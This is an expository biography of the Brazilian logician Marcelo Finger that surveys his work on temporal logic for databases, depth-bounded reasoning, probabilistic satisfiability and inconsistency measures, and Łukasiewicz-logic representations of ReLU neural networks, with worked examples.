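# Marcelo Finger: a career from temporal logic to Portuguese-language AI

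## Who is Marcelo Finger, and how did his career run?

Marcelo Finger is a computer scientist, logician and full professor at the University of São Paulo (USP) in Brazil. He works on formal logic and on natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of written or spoken language, mostly for Brazilian Portuguese. His work in logic began with reasoning about time and later expanded to reasoning with limited effort, reasoning with probabilities, and logical descriptions of neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions behind most of today's AI. He is also a principal investigator at USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), where he co-leads NLP2, the group on Portuguese.

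Most of the dates in his career come from two short, undated biographies. FAPESP's *Marcelo Finger*, from the São Paulo state research foundation, mentions nothing later than 2014 and leaves out C4AI. BrCris' *Marcelo Finger*, from a national research information portal, includes C4AI, so it must be more recent. Both give the same degrees and visiting posts. BrCris is the better source for his present rank and duties, though its name for his institute is out of date.

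### From engineering to logic

Finger earned his first degree, in electronic engineering, from USP's Polytechnic School in 1988. At Imperial College, then part of the University of London, he earned a master's in Foundations of Advanced Information Technology in 1990 and a doctorate in computing in 1994. CAPES, an agency of Brazil's education ministry, supported the doctorate. His thesis, *Changing the Past*, applies temporal logic to databases whose records of the past can change.

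His adviser was Dov Gabbay, a logician who works on temporal logic, in which a statement's truth can change over time, and more generally on how to build and combine logics. According to Finger's acknowledgements, Gabbay had supervised him since his master's. The acknowledgements also help explain why Imperial suited a student who wanted logic for computing. The college had a Temporal Logic Group, and Finger thanks five of its members for answering his questions, including Ian Hodkinson and Mark Reynolds, who were then writing a book on temporal logic with Gabbay. Some of the same circle worked on TEMPORA, a European project whose language for database rules Finger uses as an example in his thesis, so theoretical results about time could be applied to databases within the college.

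Finger continued to publish with Gabbay long after his degree. The dblp bibliography *Marcelo Finger* lists eight papers they wrote together, some with other co-authors, dating from 1992 to 2013.

### The post at USP

Neither biography gives the year Finger joined USP's mathematics, statistics and computing institute (IME-USP) or the year he became full professor. He has been a research fellow of CNPq, Brazil's federal research council, since 1996, which suggests that he was established in Brazil within about two years of his doctorate. The Portuguese text in BrCris calls him "professor titular", the top rank in a Brazilian university, while the English text has only "Professor".

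He was a visiting professor of computer science at Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse in 2011 and at Cornell University in 2012–2013. The Cornell visit is reflected in dblp, which lists a 2013 paper on probability and logic that he wrote with Ronan LeBras and two Cornell professors, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Marcelo Finger* lists two of his doctoral students at USP, Adolfo Neto (2007) and Fábio Kepler (2010). The project relies on people submitting names, so the list may be incomplete, but the two students' work is a fair sample of the laboratory's. Neto's papers with Finger are about programs that prove theorems, and Kepler's are about programs that label the words in Portuguese sentences as nouns, verbs and so on.

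Recent documents give the institute's name in two forms. According to IME-USP's *History*, a university reform created the institute in January 1970, bringing together professors of mathematics, statistics and computer science from several departments. Its original name, Instituto de Matemática e Estatística, included only the first two subjects. USP's Resolution 8,848 of 1 September 2025, published the next day, added the third, making the name Instituto de Matemática, Estatística e Ciência da Computação.

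Three days after the resolution, Fábio Kon, the institute's representative on the University Council, reported on the change to its governing assembly. The minutes, IME-USP's *Ata da 671ª Sessão (Ordinária) da Congregação* (2025), record no formal reason for it, but they note that the director had spoken to the council about the history of the computer science degree, which had turned fifty the year before, and that the institute was approaching its thousandth master's or doctoral graduate in the field. The short form IME-USP remained in use after the change, including in these minutes.

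The old name took time to disappear from official documents. In March 2026 São Paulo's education council renewed its recognition of one of the institute's degrees under the old name. USP asked for a correction, and the council issued one in May (Conselho Estadual de Educação, 2026). A June 2025 paper by Finger has "Institute of Mathematics and Statistics" under his name, which was right for its date. The byline of *O início da computação moderna* (2026), a column he published in the university's newspaper in September 2026, correctly adds computer science.

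### Prizes, panels and journals

According to FAPESP's biography, Finger received the Convocation Sesquicentennial Award in 1990, the year of his master's, and the Armstrong Prize and Medal in 1994, the year of his doctorate. The biography also lists teaching awards in 2002, 2004, 2005 and 2006.

In 2007 he won first place in the science, technology and informatics category of the Jabuti, Brazil's best-known book prize. FAPESP does not name the book. Judging by date and subject, the most likely candidate is *Lógica para computação*, a 2006 textbook that Finger wrote with Flávio Soares Corrêa da Silva and Ana Cristina Vieira de Melo. *Lógica*, a syllabus from the Federal University of Goiás, lists the textbook among its basic readings, so it has been used outside São Paulo.

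According to the same biography, Finger sits on FAPESP's computer science panel, which advises the foundation on grant applications, and holds a CNPq fellowship at level 1B, near the top of that council's scale. Both details may have changed since FAPESP wrote the page.

His editorial posts changed. FAPESP lists him as an editor of *The Scientific World Journal* and the *São Paulo Journal of Mathematical Sciences*. BrCris also lists the São Paulo journal, but has the *South American Journal of Logic* in place of *The Scientific World Journal*. Both list him as a guest editor for *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* and *Theoretical Computer Science*. He has also edited conference proceedings, including those of the 2012 Brazilian AI symposium and, with Clare Dixon, a 2017 meeting in Brasília on combining systems. Combining logics had been a main subject of his thesis.

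### How the subjects shifted

By May 2025 dblp listed 39 journal items and 56 conference papers under Finger's name, and their titles show how his subjects changed. Much of his work in the 1990s was on time, databases and combining logics, alongside proof methods for non-classical logics. In the 2000s the most common theme was approximate reasoning, often with his USP colleague Renata Wassermann, but he also published a series of papers on pooling the idle power of desktop computers. Probability became the main subject in the 2010s, largely in papers with Glauber De Bona, and towards the end of the decade Sandro Preto became a regular co-author on many-valued logic. Since 2020 that work has extended to neural networks, but there are now more papers on Portuguese text and speech. His work on language began earlier, with a 1997 paper on parsing sentences, written with Gabbay and two others,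 and his work with Kepler on Portuguese dates from 2006. Databases have faded as a subject, and although FAPESP's biography includes them among his research topics, the list in BrCris does not.

### The basic concepts

A *logic system* is a formal language with a precise account of when its formulas are true and rules for deriving some formulas from others. The first example in Finger's thesis is classical propositional logic. Letters such as p and q stand for whole statements, and the symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") build formulas from them. If p is "the library is open" and q is "the reading room is lit", then p → q means "if the library is open, the reading room is lit". The thesis gives this logic twelve axioms, or starting formulas, and two rules. The first rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B. The second allows a letter in an axiom to be replaced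 by any formula, provided that the same formula replaces every occurrence of that letter.

A *valuation* is an assignment of truth values to formulas. In classical logic the values are true and false, and once the letters have their values the rest follows. The formula p ∧ q is true when both parts are, and p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Two letters allow four valuations:

| p | q | p → q | ¬q |
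|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true |

Other logics use other kinds of valuation. In temporal logic, values can change over time, so p may be true at noon and false at midnight. In Łukasiewicz logic, which matters for Finger's later work, a value can be any number from 0 to 1, and "the reading room is lit" might have the value 0.7 on a dim afternoon.

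*Satisfiability* is the question of whether some valuation makes all the given formulas true at once. The pair p → q and ¬q is satisfiable because the last row of the table makes both true (the library is shut and the room is dark). If p is added, no row makes all three true, so the set is unsatisfiable and anyone who asserts all three is wrong about at least one.

Checking every row of a truth table is easy with two letters but impractical with many, because each new letter doubles the number of rows. Thirty letters give more than a billion rows. Better methods avoid most of that work on many problems, but they probably can't eliminate it in every case. Much of Finger's research concerns what a reasoner can do when a problem requires too much computation.

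Soundness and completeness both compare what the rules can prove with what is *valid*, meaning true under every valuation. The formula p ∨ ¬p is valid, since the library is either open or not. A system is *sound* if its rules prove only valid formulas. Suppose we added a rule that let us infer A from A → B and B. From "if the library is open, the room is lit" and "the room is lit", we could infer that the library is open, even though the cleaners may have left the lights on. With that rule the system could prove even contradictions, so it would no longer be sound.

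*Completeness* is the converse property, that the rules prove every valid formula. The last of the twelve axioms in the thesis is ¬¬p → p, "if p is not untrue, p is true". Without it the system is still sound but no longer complete, because the remaining eleven axioms cannot prove ¬¬p → p, which is valid. Finger's thesis explains why logicians prize completeness with a remark from a lecture that Yuri Gurevich gave at Imperial. Calling a formula valid is a claim about all valuations, of which there may be infinitely many, but a completeness theorem guarantees that every valid formula has a proof, which is a single finite object.

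A logic is *decidable* if an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. Classical propositional logic is decidable because an algorithm can fill in a formula's truth table and check for a row where the formula is false. First-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" and can describe individual objects, is not decidable. It has a complete set of rules, so a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but for some invalid formulas the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop. A complete logic can therefore be undecidable, so a logician who designs a new system has to establish the two properties separately.

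A *corpus* is a large, organised collection of texts or recordings that researchers use to study a language or train models. If a corpus of Brazilian Portuguese records where each text came from, a linguist could use it to compare how often *você* and *tu*, which both mean "you", appear in court rulings and on social media. Finger is a co-author of one such corpus, Carolina. According to its full title, it includes information on the provenance and type of its texts.

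A *language model* is a program that has learned from a corpus how probable words are in a given context. Given *o gato bebeu o …* ("the cat drank the …"), a reasonable model of Portuguese will give *leite* (milk) a much higher probability than *telhado* (roof). It learns this preference from the texts, not from a list of what cats drink. Some models predict only the next word. Others, called encoders, use the words on both sides of a gap. Context on both sides helps with a word like *casa*, which is a noun in *a casa é grande* ("the house is big") and a verb in *ela casa amanhã* ("she is getting married tomorrow"). In 2024, Finger and six colleagues presented PeLLE, a family of encoders for Brazilian Portuguese.

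## What did he add to the logic of time and of limited reasoning?

The main operators in Finger's temporal logic are Since and Until, which the logician Hans Kamp introduced in 1968. S(A, B) is true now if A was true at some earlier moment and B has been true at every moment in between. For example, if A is "someone switches the lamp on" and B is "the lamp is lit", then S(A, B) is true at noon if someone switched the lamp on at nine and it has stayed lit. It is false if a power cut put the lamp out at eleven and it came back on by itself. U(A, B) is true now if A will be true at some later moment and B will be true at every moment until then.

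Simpler operators can be defined from these two. F A, "A will be true at some time", is U(A, ⊤), where ⊤ is a formula that is always true, so the second condition is always met. P A is defined in the same way for the past. G A means that A will always be true, and H A means that A always was true.

### Temporalisation

In *Adding a Temporal Dimension to a Logic System* (1992), Finger and Gabbay gave a general method, which they called temporalisation, for putting a temporal logic T on top of another logic L to form T(L). L can be any logic that includes classical propositional logic, such as a logic of belief with an operator B for "Ana believes that".

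The method first sorts the formulas of L by their outermost symbol. For some, this is ¬, ∧ or another classical connective, as in ¬Bp and Bp ∧ Bq. Finger and Gabbay call the rest *monolithic*, including Bp and B(p ∧ q), whose outermost symbol is B. T(L) treats each monolithic formula as an atom, an indivisible unit like the letter p, and builds larger formulas from these atoms with ¬, ∧, S and U. F Bp, for example, means "Ana will believe p".

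The sorting prevents an ambiguity. T has its own ∧, so if every formula of L counted as an atom, Bp ∧ Bq could be read as either a single atom or two atoms joined by ∧. A definition that works through a formula's structure could then give two answers for the same formula.

B F p, "Ana believes that p will be true", is not a formula of T(L), because temporal operators can apply to formulas of L but the operators of L cannot apply to temporal formulas. The reason for this restriction is how the models work. A model of T(L) is a flow of time, meaning a set of moments with an earlier-than relation, together with a separate model of L for each moment. Bp is true at noon if noon's model makes it true under the ordinary rules of L, and F Bp is true at noon if the model for some later moment makes Bp true. But B F p could not be evaluated at noon, because noon's model contains nothing about one o'clock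 and L has no rule for F.

The proof system consists of the axioms and rules of T plus a new rule that every theorem of L is also a theorem of T(L). Finger and Gabbay then showed which properties carry over.

| Property of T(L) | What it requires | Flow of time |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | T and L are sound | any |
| Completeness | T and L are complete | linear |
| Decidability | T and L are decidable, and T is complete | linear |
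| Conservativeness: T(L) proves no formula of L that L could not prove already | T is sound and L is complete | any |
| Separation: every formula splits into parts purely about the past, present or future | nothing further about L | like the integers or the real numbers |

Time is linear when, of any two different moments, one comes before the other. Separation matters for computing because Gabbay had proposed reading a separated formula as an instruction to make the future part true if the past and present part holds.

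The completeness proof must find a model for every consistent formula of T(L), that is, every formula from which the rules derive no contradiction. Finger and Gabbay replace each monolithic formula with a new letter, which gives an ordinary temporal formula, and then use the completeness of T to get a model. This replacement alone loses the logical connections between the formulas of L. In the belief logic, B(p → q) and Bp together imply Bq, but the translation replaces the three formulas with unrelated letters. A temporal model could make the first two letters true and the third false at the same moment, but no model of L gives the corresponding formulas those truth values.

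So before translating, they list every combination of the formula's monolithic parts and their negations that L can refute, and add to the formula a statement that none of these combinations ever occurs. This statement is a theorem of T(L), so adding it cannot make a consistent formula inconsistent. In the resulting temporal model, whatever holds at each moment is consistent in L. Since L is complete, there is a model of L for each moment, and assigning these models to their moments gives a model of the original formula.

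The ban on B F p is a real limitation that also affects first-order logic. "Everyone now on the staff will one day retire" needs F inside "for all", which T(L) does not permit if L supplies only complete sentences. Finger and Gabbay also considered a version that accepts formulas with free variables. It can express "whatever x is, if people believe x now, x will happen", but it has no finite set of axioms over linear flows that contain the natural numbers. They gain expressive power but lose the neat transfer of completeness.

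### Changing the past

Finger's thesis is mainly about what happens when someone changes a database's record of the past. Suppose that in March a company's database shows that an employee's salary has been 3,000 since January, and in April the company corrects this to 3,500 since January. The salary recorded for February then depends on whether one checks the database before or after the correction.

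| State of the database | Salary for January | Salary for February | Salary for March |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| In April, after the correction | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

Finger evaluates each formula at a pair of dates. The first is *valid time*, the date the information is about, and the second is *transaction time*, the date of the database state. Suppose a database gives an employee's February salary as 3,000 in March and as 3,500 in April, after a correction. "The salary is 3,000" is then true at (February, March) and false at (February, April). A logic with one time dimension assigns the sentence a single truth value in February, so it cannot represent both the correction and the figure used in the March payroll.

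Each dimension has its own operators. For example, P̄ means "in some earlier state of the database". At (February, April), "the salary is 3,500" and P̄ "the salary is 3,000" are both true, so the logic can describe the correction as well as the corrected salary.

The problem becomes practical when a database also acts on its data. Finger (1993), in *Handling Database Updates in Two-dimensional Temporal Logic*, gives the example of a rule that prints pay cheques on the eve of payday. On 26 October 1990 it prints a cheque for $1,000 for a Mr Jones. On 31 October the company retroactively raises his salary to $1,200. The cheque matched the record when it was printed, but the revised record no longer justifies it. Finger calls such an action *non-supported*. He wants the system to detect it, and leaves the remedy to the user or to further rules.

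The thesis generalises this case. A rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that" can be an instruction to carry out now, or a claim that should be true of every date in the recorded history. A change to the recorded past can make the claim false even though the system followed every instruction. Finger calls the result a *time paradox*. He classifies the ways paradoxes arise and gives algorithms, which he proves correct, to detect several types.

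He also uses the two dimensions to distinguish two kinds of database. A valid-time database records the history of the world and allows corrections to any date. A transaction-time database records only when it held each piece of data, so nobody can revise its past. The two differ in the updates they permit, so nobody can tell them apart by querying the past or present.

### Combining two logics of time

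Temporalising a temporal logic is one way to get two dimensions of time, but the resulting logic can express little about how they interact. For instance, it cannot express that moving to a later month and then to a later database state is equivalent to making the two moves in the opposite order. In *Combining Temporal Logic Systems*, Finger and Gabbay (1996) compared temporalisation with three alternatives and examined whether each method preserves soundness, completeness and decidability.

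In the *independent combination*, operators of either logic can appear inside those of the other. All three properties carry over because each formula alternates between the two logics only finitely many times, so it belongs to a finite chain of temporalisations, to which the earlier results apply. That the order of moves does not matter can be expressed in this logic but is not guaranteed, because its models need not form a plane with two coordinates.

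The *full join* uses such planes, and there the order of moves really does not matter. A complete set of axioms exists for planes built from linear flows in general. However, work by the logician Yde Venema implies that no finite set exists when both dimensions are the integers, the natural choice for a database that counts months and updates. Decidability does not carry over in general either.

Finger and Gabbay's compromise, the *restricted join*, limits the second dimension to integer-like time and to two operators, "in the next state" and "in the previous state". Both operators can be moved inwards through a formula until they apply only to single letters. For example, "in the next state, p and q" is equivalent to "p in the next state and q in the next state". Treating "p in the next state" as a new letter leaves a formula with only one time dimension, and all three properties carry over.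 Venema had asked whether the two-dimensional logic had a well-behaved fragment, and the restricted join is one. It is also strong enough for Finger's databases. In his thesis he uses its operators to pick out "now", the points where the two dates coincide, and to state that updates never change the past.

*The Unrestricted Addition of a Temporal Dimension to a Logic System* (2000), by Finger and Weiss, removed the restriction of the 1992 results to linear time. The original proof requires a way to express that certain combinations never occur. In linear time, "not now, not at any time before and not at any time after" is enough. But if time branches into two futures, a moment on one branch is neither before nor after a moment on the other, so the statement does not cover it.

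Finger and Weiss avoid the problem by covering only the moments that can affect the formula. The truth of S(p, q) depends on the present and on moments one step into the past. A formula with U inside S may also require a step back followed by a step forward. Every formula involves only finitely many such sequences of steps, so a finite statement can exclude the bad combinations wherever they matter. Any model of L works at the other moments. Completeness and decidability then carry over for every flow of time, and the result extends to the independent combination.

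Other researchers have used temporalisation in their own systems. In 2004 Massimo Franceschet and Angelo Montanari used temporalised logics, with matching automata, to reason about systems described at both coarse and fine time scales.

### Reasoning with limited effort

A decidable logic can still be too slow to use. The number of combinations to test in the 1992 procedure for T(L) can double with each extra connective, growing exponentially like the rows of a truth table. Yet standard logic models a reasoner who already recognises every consequence of what they know.

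From 2001 Finger and Renata Wassermann studied weaker logics that approach classical logic in stages. In some of them, a chosen set of propositional letters obeys the classical rules while the others obey looser ones, and enlarging the set brings the system closer to classical logic. In 2004 Finger, writing alone, tried limiting *bivalence*, the principle that every formula is either true or false. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth-bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) has the same central idea.

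In a proof, bivalence permits a case split. The reasoner supposes first that A is true, then that A is false, and keeps whatever follows in both cases. D'Agostino and his co-authors measure the difficulty of an inference by its *depth*, the number of case splits that must be nested inside one another. At depth 0 there are no case splits, and the reasoner uses only information they already have.

*An Informational View of Classical Logic* (D'Agostino, 2015) uses three values to make "already in hand" precise. A reasoner may have the information that a formula is true, the information that it is false, or neither, which the table below calls "unknown".

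| A ∨ B | B true | B false | B unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true |
| **A false** | true | false | unknown |
| **A unknown** | true | unknown | unknown or true |

The last entry has two possible values, an idea D'Agostino takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone who glimpses a small animal may know that it is a mouse or a chipmunk without knowing which. With other pairs of unknown statements, they may not know whether at least one is true. So the values of the parts don't always determine the value of the whole statement.

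The conclusion q follows at depth 0 from the premises p ∨ q and ¬p. Since ¬p is true, p is false, which leaves only the middle row. In that row, p ∨ q is true only if q is true.

The premises p ∨ q, p → r and q → r also imply r in classical logic, but not at depth 0. When p, q and r are all unknown, the table allows p ∨ q to be true, and the corresponding table for → allows both implications to be true. A reasoner can therefore hold all three premises without holding r. One case split is enough to reach r. If p is true, r follows from p → r. If p is false, q follows from p ∨ q, and then r from q → r. Both cases give r without a further split, so the depth is 1.

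Under these tables, no formula is valid at depth 0, not even p ∨ ¬p, because a reasoner with no information can leave everything unknown. Replacing a formula with a classically equivalent one can also change what follows from it. For example, ¬p ∨ ¬q does not follow from ¬(p ∧ q) at depth 0, although the two are equivalent in classical logic. Depth therefore measures the effort of reasoning from a particular wording as well as the strength of the information.

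Each fixed depth is *tractable*, meaning that the time needed to check an inference grows no faster than some fixed power of its length. If a problem has n formulas to split on, there are n choices for one level of splitting and about n² for two, so the search stays manageable when the depth is fixed. As the depth increases, the sequence approaches classical logic. An inference never needs more nested splits than it has letters, because splitting on every letter gives each one a definite value, which amounts to filling in the whole truth table. Every classically valid inference can therefore be proved at some finite depth, but no single depth is enough for all of them.

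Using depth as the measure has a practical precedent. D'Agostino and colleagues show that their framework also covers several existing proof methods, including Stålmarck's method, which engineers have used successfully to verify systems. The framework is still an idealised description of how people reason. D'Agostino points out that people can miss even easy consequences, and that depth-0 reasoning also takes some effort.

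Work on the hierarchy has continued, mostly without Finger. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas extend the approach to three non-classical logics in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*. Solares-Rojas, Majer and Miranda-Perea (2025) recast a version of the classical hierarchy in terms of games in *Game semantics for weak depth-bounded approximations to CPL*.

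## How did he join logic to probability and then to neural networks?

Around 2010 Finger moved from studying reasoning with limited time to studying reasoning with uncertain facts. He took up probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT), the problem of deciding whether the probabilities assigned to several formulas can all hold together. The problem goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Nils Nilsson introduced it to AI researchers in 1986.

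### Probabilities over possible worlds

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow (A) a probability of 0.6, wind (B) 0.7, and both (A ∧ B) 0.2. Each of the four valuations, or possible worlds, has an unknown probability.

| World | Probability | A | B | A ∧ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain and wind | w₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rain only | w₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wind only | w₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

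The probability of a formula is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, so the forecast turns into linear equations:

- w₁ + w₂ = 0.6
- w₁ + w₃ = 0.7
- w₁ = 0.2
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1, with no w below 0

These give w₂ = 0.4 and w₃ = 0.5, which leaves −0.1 for w₄. No probability can be negative, so the forecast is unsatisfiable. A quicker way to see this is to add 0.6 and 0.7, which gives 1.3, so rain and wind must overlap by at least 0.3.

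In general, the equations are Mπ = p, where p lists the stated probabilities, π lists the unknown probabilities of the worlds, and M has a 1 wherever a world makes a formula true. With n letters, M has 2ⁿ columns, so it soon becomes as impractical as a truth table. But if k stated probabilities are consistent, some solution uses at most k + 1 worlds, so a proposed solution is quick to check. PSAT is NP-complete, so no known method finds a solution quickly in every case. Classical satisfiability, also NP-complete, is the special case where every stated probability is 1.

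### Two algorithms and a phase transition

In *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011), Finger and De Bona presented two algorithms. Both begin by separating what is certain from what is probable, so that only single letters have probabilities below 1. For the forecast, this means adding a letter C, the certain formula C ↔ (A ∧ B), and a probability of 0.2 for C. Some problems already have this form, such as their example in which at least two of three friends are at a bar every night, yet each claims to go on only 60% of nights. They can't all be telling the truth, because the average would then be 1.8 friends a night, which is fewer than two.

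One algorithm translates the whole problem into classical satisfiability, for which fast solvers exist. It writes the unknown probabilities in binary, with a letter for each digit, and expresses the arithmetic as formulas. The translation produces large formulas, and the hardest problems with six stated probabilities were already almost impractical to solve.

The other algorithm, column generation, works on the equations without writing out all the columns. It starts with a solution that ignores the formulas that are certain, then adds worlds that satisfy them. It would run as follows on the forecast.

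| World | At the start | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| neither, C false | 0.3 | 0 |
| wind only, C false | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| rain only, C false | 0 | 0.3 |
| rain and wind, C true | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| rain and wind, C false | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both columns of numbers give A, B and C the right probabilities, but the last world is impossible because C means "rain and wind". A satisfiability solver searches for a possible world that can take probability from the impossible one. It finds "rain only", which lowers the impossible world's probability from 0.4 to 0.1. No other possible world can lower it further, so the probabilities of A, B and C cannot all hold together.

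Finger and De Bona also looked for a *phase transition* in PSAT, which nobody had reported as far as they knew. Researchers often test satisfiability solvers on random clauses, each joining three letters or negated letters with "or". Almost every problem is satisfiable when there are few clauses per letter, and almost none is when there are many. Gent and Walsh, in *The SAT Phase Transition*, found that the switch is sharp and that the hardest problems lie close to it. For three-letter clauses, it comes at about 4.3 clauses per letter.

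| Method | Letters | Stated probabilities | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 40 | 4 | near 4 clauses per letter |
| Column generation with a satisfiability solver | 150 | 12 | near 3.9 |
| Older linear programming | 40 | 4 | none found |

The older method ran on exactly the same problems as the translation. Correct methods must agree on which problems are satisfiable, so the switch must have remained without the peak in running time around it. The peak therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. The older method was much slower, and Finger and De Bona thought this was mainly because it treats every certain formula as another probability equation. By 2015 they had compared several more variants, some of which partly hid the peak.

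Away from the peak, their column-generation method could handle larger problems. It solved one with 50 probabilities and 400 letters in 0.76 seconds, and took 29.4 seconds to show that another with 100 probabilities and 200 letters was unsatisfiable. While Finger was at Cornell, he, Le Bras and colleagues applied a version that looks for the best probability distribution to the discovery of new materials, in *Solutions for Hard and Soft Constraints Using Optimized Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2013).

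### How inconsistent is a forecast?

A PSAT solver can detect that a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent, but it doesn't distinguish slight inconsistency from severe inconsistency. Bets can. In *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, Finger (2019) describes a bookmaker, Alice, who uses her probabilities as prices. If she assigns rain a probability of 0.6, she will buy or sell, at a price of 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Bob chooses which tickets to trade and whether to buy or sell each one. A *Dutch book* is a set of trades that loses Alice money in every possible world. Bruno de Finetti proved that Bob can find one exactly when her probabilities are inconsistent.

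Suppose Alice uses the forecast. Bob sells her a ticket on rain and a ticket on wind for 1.3 in total, and buys from her a ticket on both for 0.2, so she has paid a net 1.1.

| World | Alice collects | Alice pays | Her final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain and wind | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| rain only | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| wind only | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

She is certain to lose at least 0.1. But that number alone is a poor measure of inconsistency, since Bob could trade a hundred tickets of each kind and be sure of 10. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books as a yes-or-no test of the probabilities that AI agents give. Measuring the degree of inconsistency requires a limit on the stakes. If Bob can trade at most one ticket of each kind, 0.1 is the most he can guarantee himself.

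AI researchers had been measuring inconsistency in another way. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) proposes measuring it by the size of the smallest change to the stated probabilities that would make them consistent. For the forecast, this distance is 0.1, which can be achieved by raising 0.2 to 0.3, and it equals Alice's sure loss.

De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that the distance measures used in AI coincide with the Dutch book measures used in philosophy. Each way of measuring distance corresponds to its own limit on the stakes. For example, if Bob's stakes may total only one ticket, his best guaranteed gain is a third of 0.1, or about 0.033. That is also the least amount by which each of the three probabilities must move if they share the correction equally. Linear programs can compute such measures,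 which makes them practical as well as meaningful.

De Bona and Finger also proved that no measure can have all three of the following properties, which researchers had wanted. *Consistency* requires a value of zero for consistent sets and only for those. *Continuity* requires that small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the measure. *Independence* requires that removing a statement leave the measure unchanged if the statement belongs to no minimal inconsistent set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. The 2012 work had listed all three among the properties of its measure.

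A ball that can be only red, blue or green shows the conflict. If red has probability 0.5, blue 0.5 and green 0.2, the total is 1.2, so the set is inconsistent and its measure must be above zero, although any two of the statements are compatible. If blue rises to 0.501, red and blue are inconsistent by themselves, and green no longer belongs to any minimal inconsistent set. By independence, the measure must now equal that of red and blue alone, which is close to zero because their total exceeds 1 by only 0.001. A tiny increase in blue has made the measure drop suddenly, which breaks continuity. De Bona and Finger resolve the conflict by weakening independence. That seems the right choice, since green plainly adds to the inconsistency even when red and blue already conflict.

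### From probabilities to degrees of truth

From 2018 Finger and Sandro Preto extended PSAT to Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values run from 0 to 1. These values are not probabilities. The probability of "rain or wind" depends on how much the two overlap, but in Łukasiewicz logic the values of the parts always fix the value of the whole. If φ has value x and ψ has value y, then:

- ¬φ has value 1 − x
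- φ ⊕ ψ, a form of "or", has value x + y, capped at 1
- φ → ψ has value 1 exactly when x is no greater than y
- φ ↔ ψ has value 1 exactly when x and y are equal

A formula of this logic therefore computes a function. Robert McNaughton showed in 1951 that the functions computed this way are exactly those whose graphs consist of flat pieces joined without gaps, where every coefficient is a whole number. Many neural networks also compute functions made of flat pieces. They are usually built from ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with 0. But a network's weights are rarely whole numbers, and no single Łukasiewicz formula can compute even x/3.

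Preto and Finger get round this with side conditions. They represent a function by one formula together with a set of other formulas that must all have value 1. For x/3, the input is the value of a letter X, the output is the value of a letter Z, and there are three side conditions:

- T ↔ ¬(T ⊕ T), which forces T to be 1/3, the only number that equals 1 minus twice itself
- Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, which makes three times Z, capped at 1, equal to X
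- Z → T, which keeps Z from exceeding 1/3

If X is 0.6, Z must be 0.2. The last condition matters only when X is 1. Without it, Z could be 0.5 or 0.9, because tripling either value and capping the result at 1 gives 1.

### A small network and its regions

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, use a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The hidden units compute 4/3·x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 1/2. The output unit adds their results and 1/2, then cuts the total off at 0 and 1. For the input (1/8, 1/2):

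- 4/3·x₁ − x₂ is 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3, which ReLU changes to 0
- x₁ − x₂ + 1/2 is 1/8, which stays as it is
- the output is 0 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8

Nearby inputs also switch off one hidden unit and leave the other on, so the output for all of them is x₁ − x₂ + 1. The 2025 method divides the inputs into such regions, each with its own linear formula. It then combines the formulas using maximum and minimum, which Łukasiewicz logic can express.

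The method's difficulty is the number of possible regions. Every hidden unit can be on or off, and the output can be at 0, at 1 or in between. The small network has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and one with 50 hidden units has more than three quadrillion. Most combinations correspond to empty regions, and the program discards many of them early. Among 1,100 random networks, the largest number of regions was 1,852, in a network with five hidden layers of ten units. Networks with ten layers of five units never had more than 228, so width was more of a problem than depth. The combination by maximum and minimum also requires the regions to satisfy the *lattice property*, which failed for one of the 1,100 networks. Preto and Finger, whose work had support from C4AI, expected the method to have trouble with networks of realistic size.

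### The logical twin

Another approach is to translate the network into a formula unit by unit. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) build on their construction of this kind to determine when two ReLU networks compute the same function. Apart from certain degenerate cases, two networks do so exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic, extended where the weights are not whole numbers, can turn one network's formula into the other's. This result is theoretically deeper than a compact translation, but their construction can produce very large formulas.

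A hidden unit's output can exceed 1, the highest truth value, so Zhang and Bölcskei's construction splits such a unit into several, each covering one stretch of its range. In the small network, the hidden units can reach 4/3 and 3/2, so each becomes two. A unit that can reach 1,000 becomes 1,001 units, although 1,000 takes only ten binary digits to write.

In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) keep the unit-by-unit plan but rescale instead of splitting. They divide each hidden unit's sum by its largest possible value and multiply that unit's weights in the next layer by the same value. The small network's hidden units become x₁ − 3/4·x₂ and 2/3·x₁ − 2/3·x₂ + 1/3, and their weights in the output unit become 4/3 and 3/2. The input (1/8, 1/2) now gives hidden values of 0 and 1/12, and the output is 3/2 × 1/12 + 1/2 = 5/8, as before.

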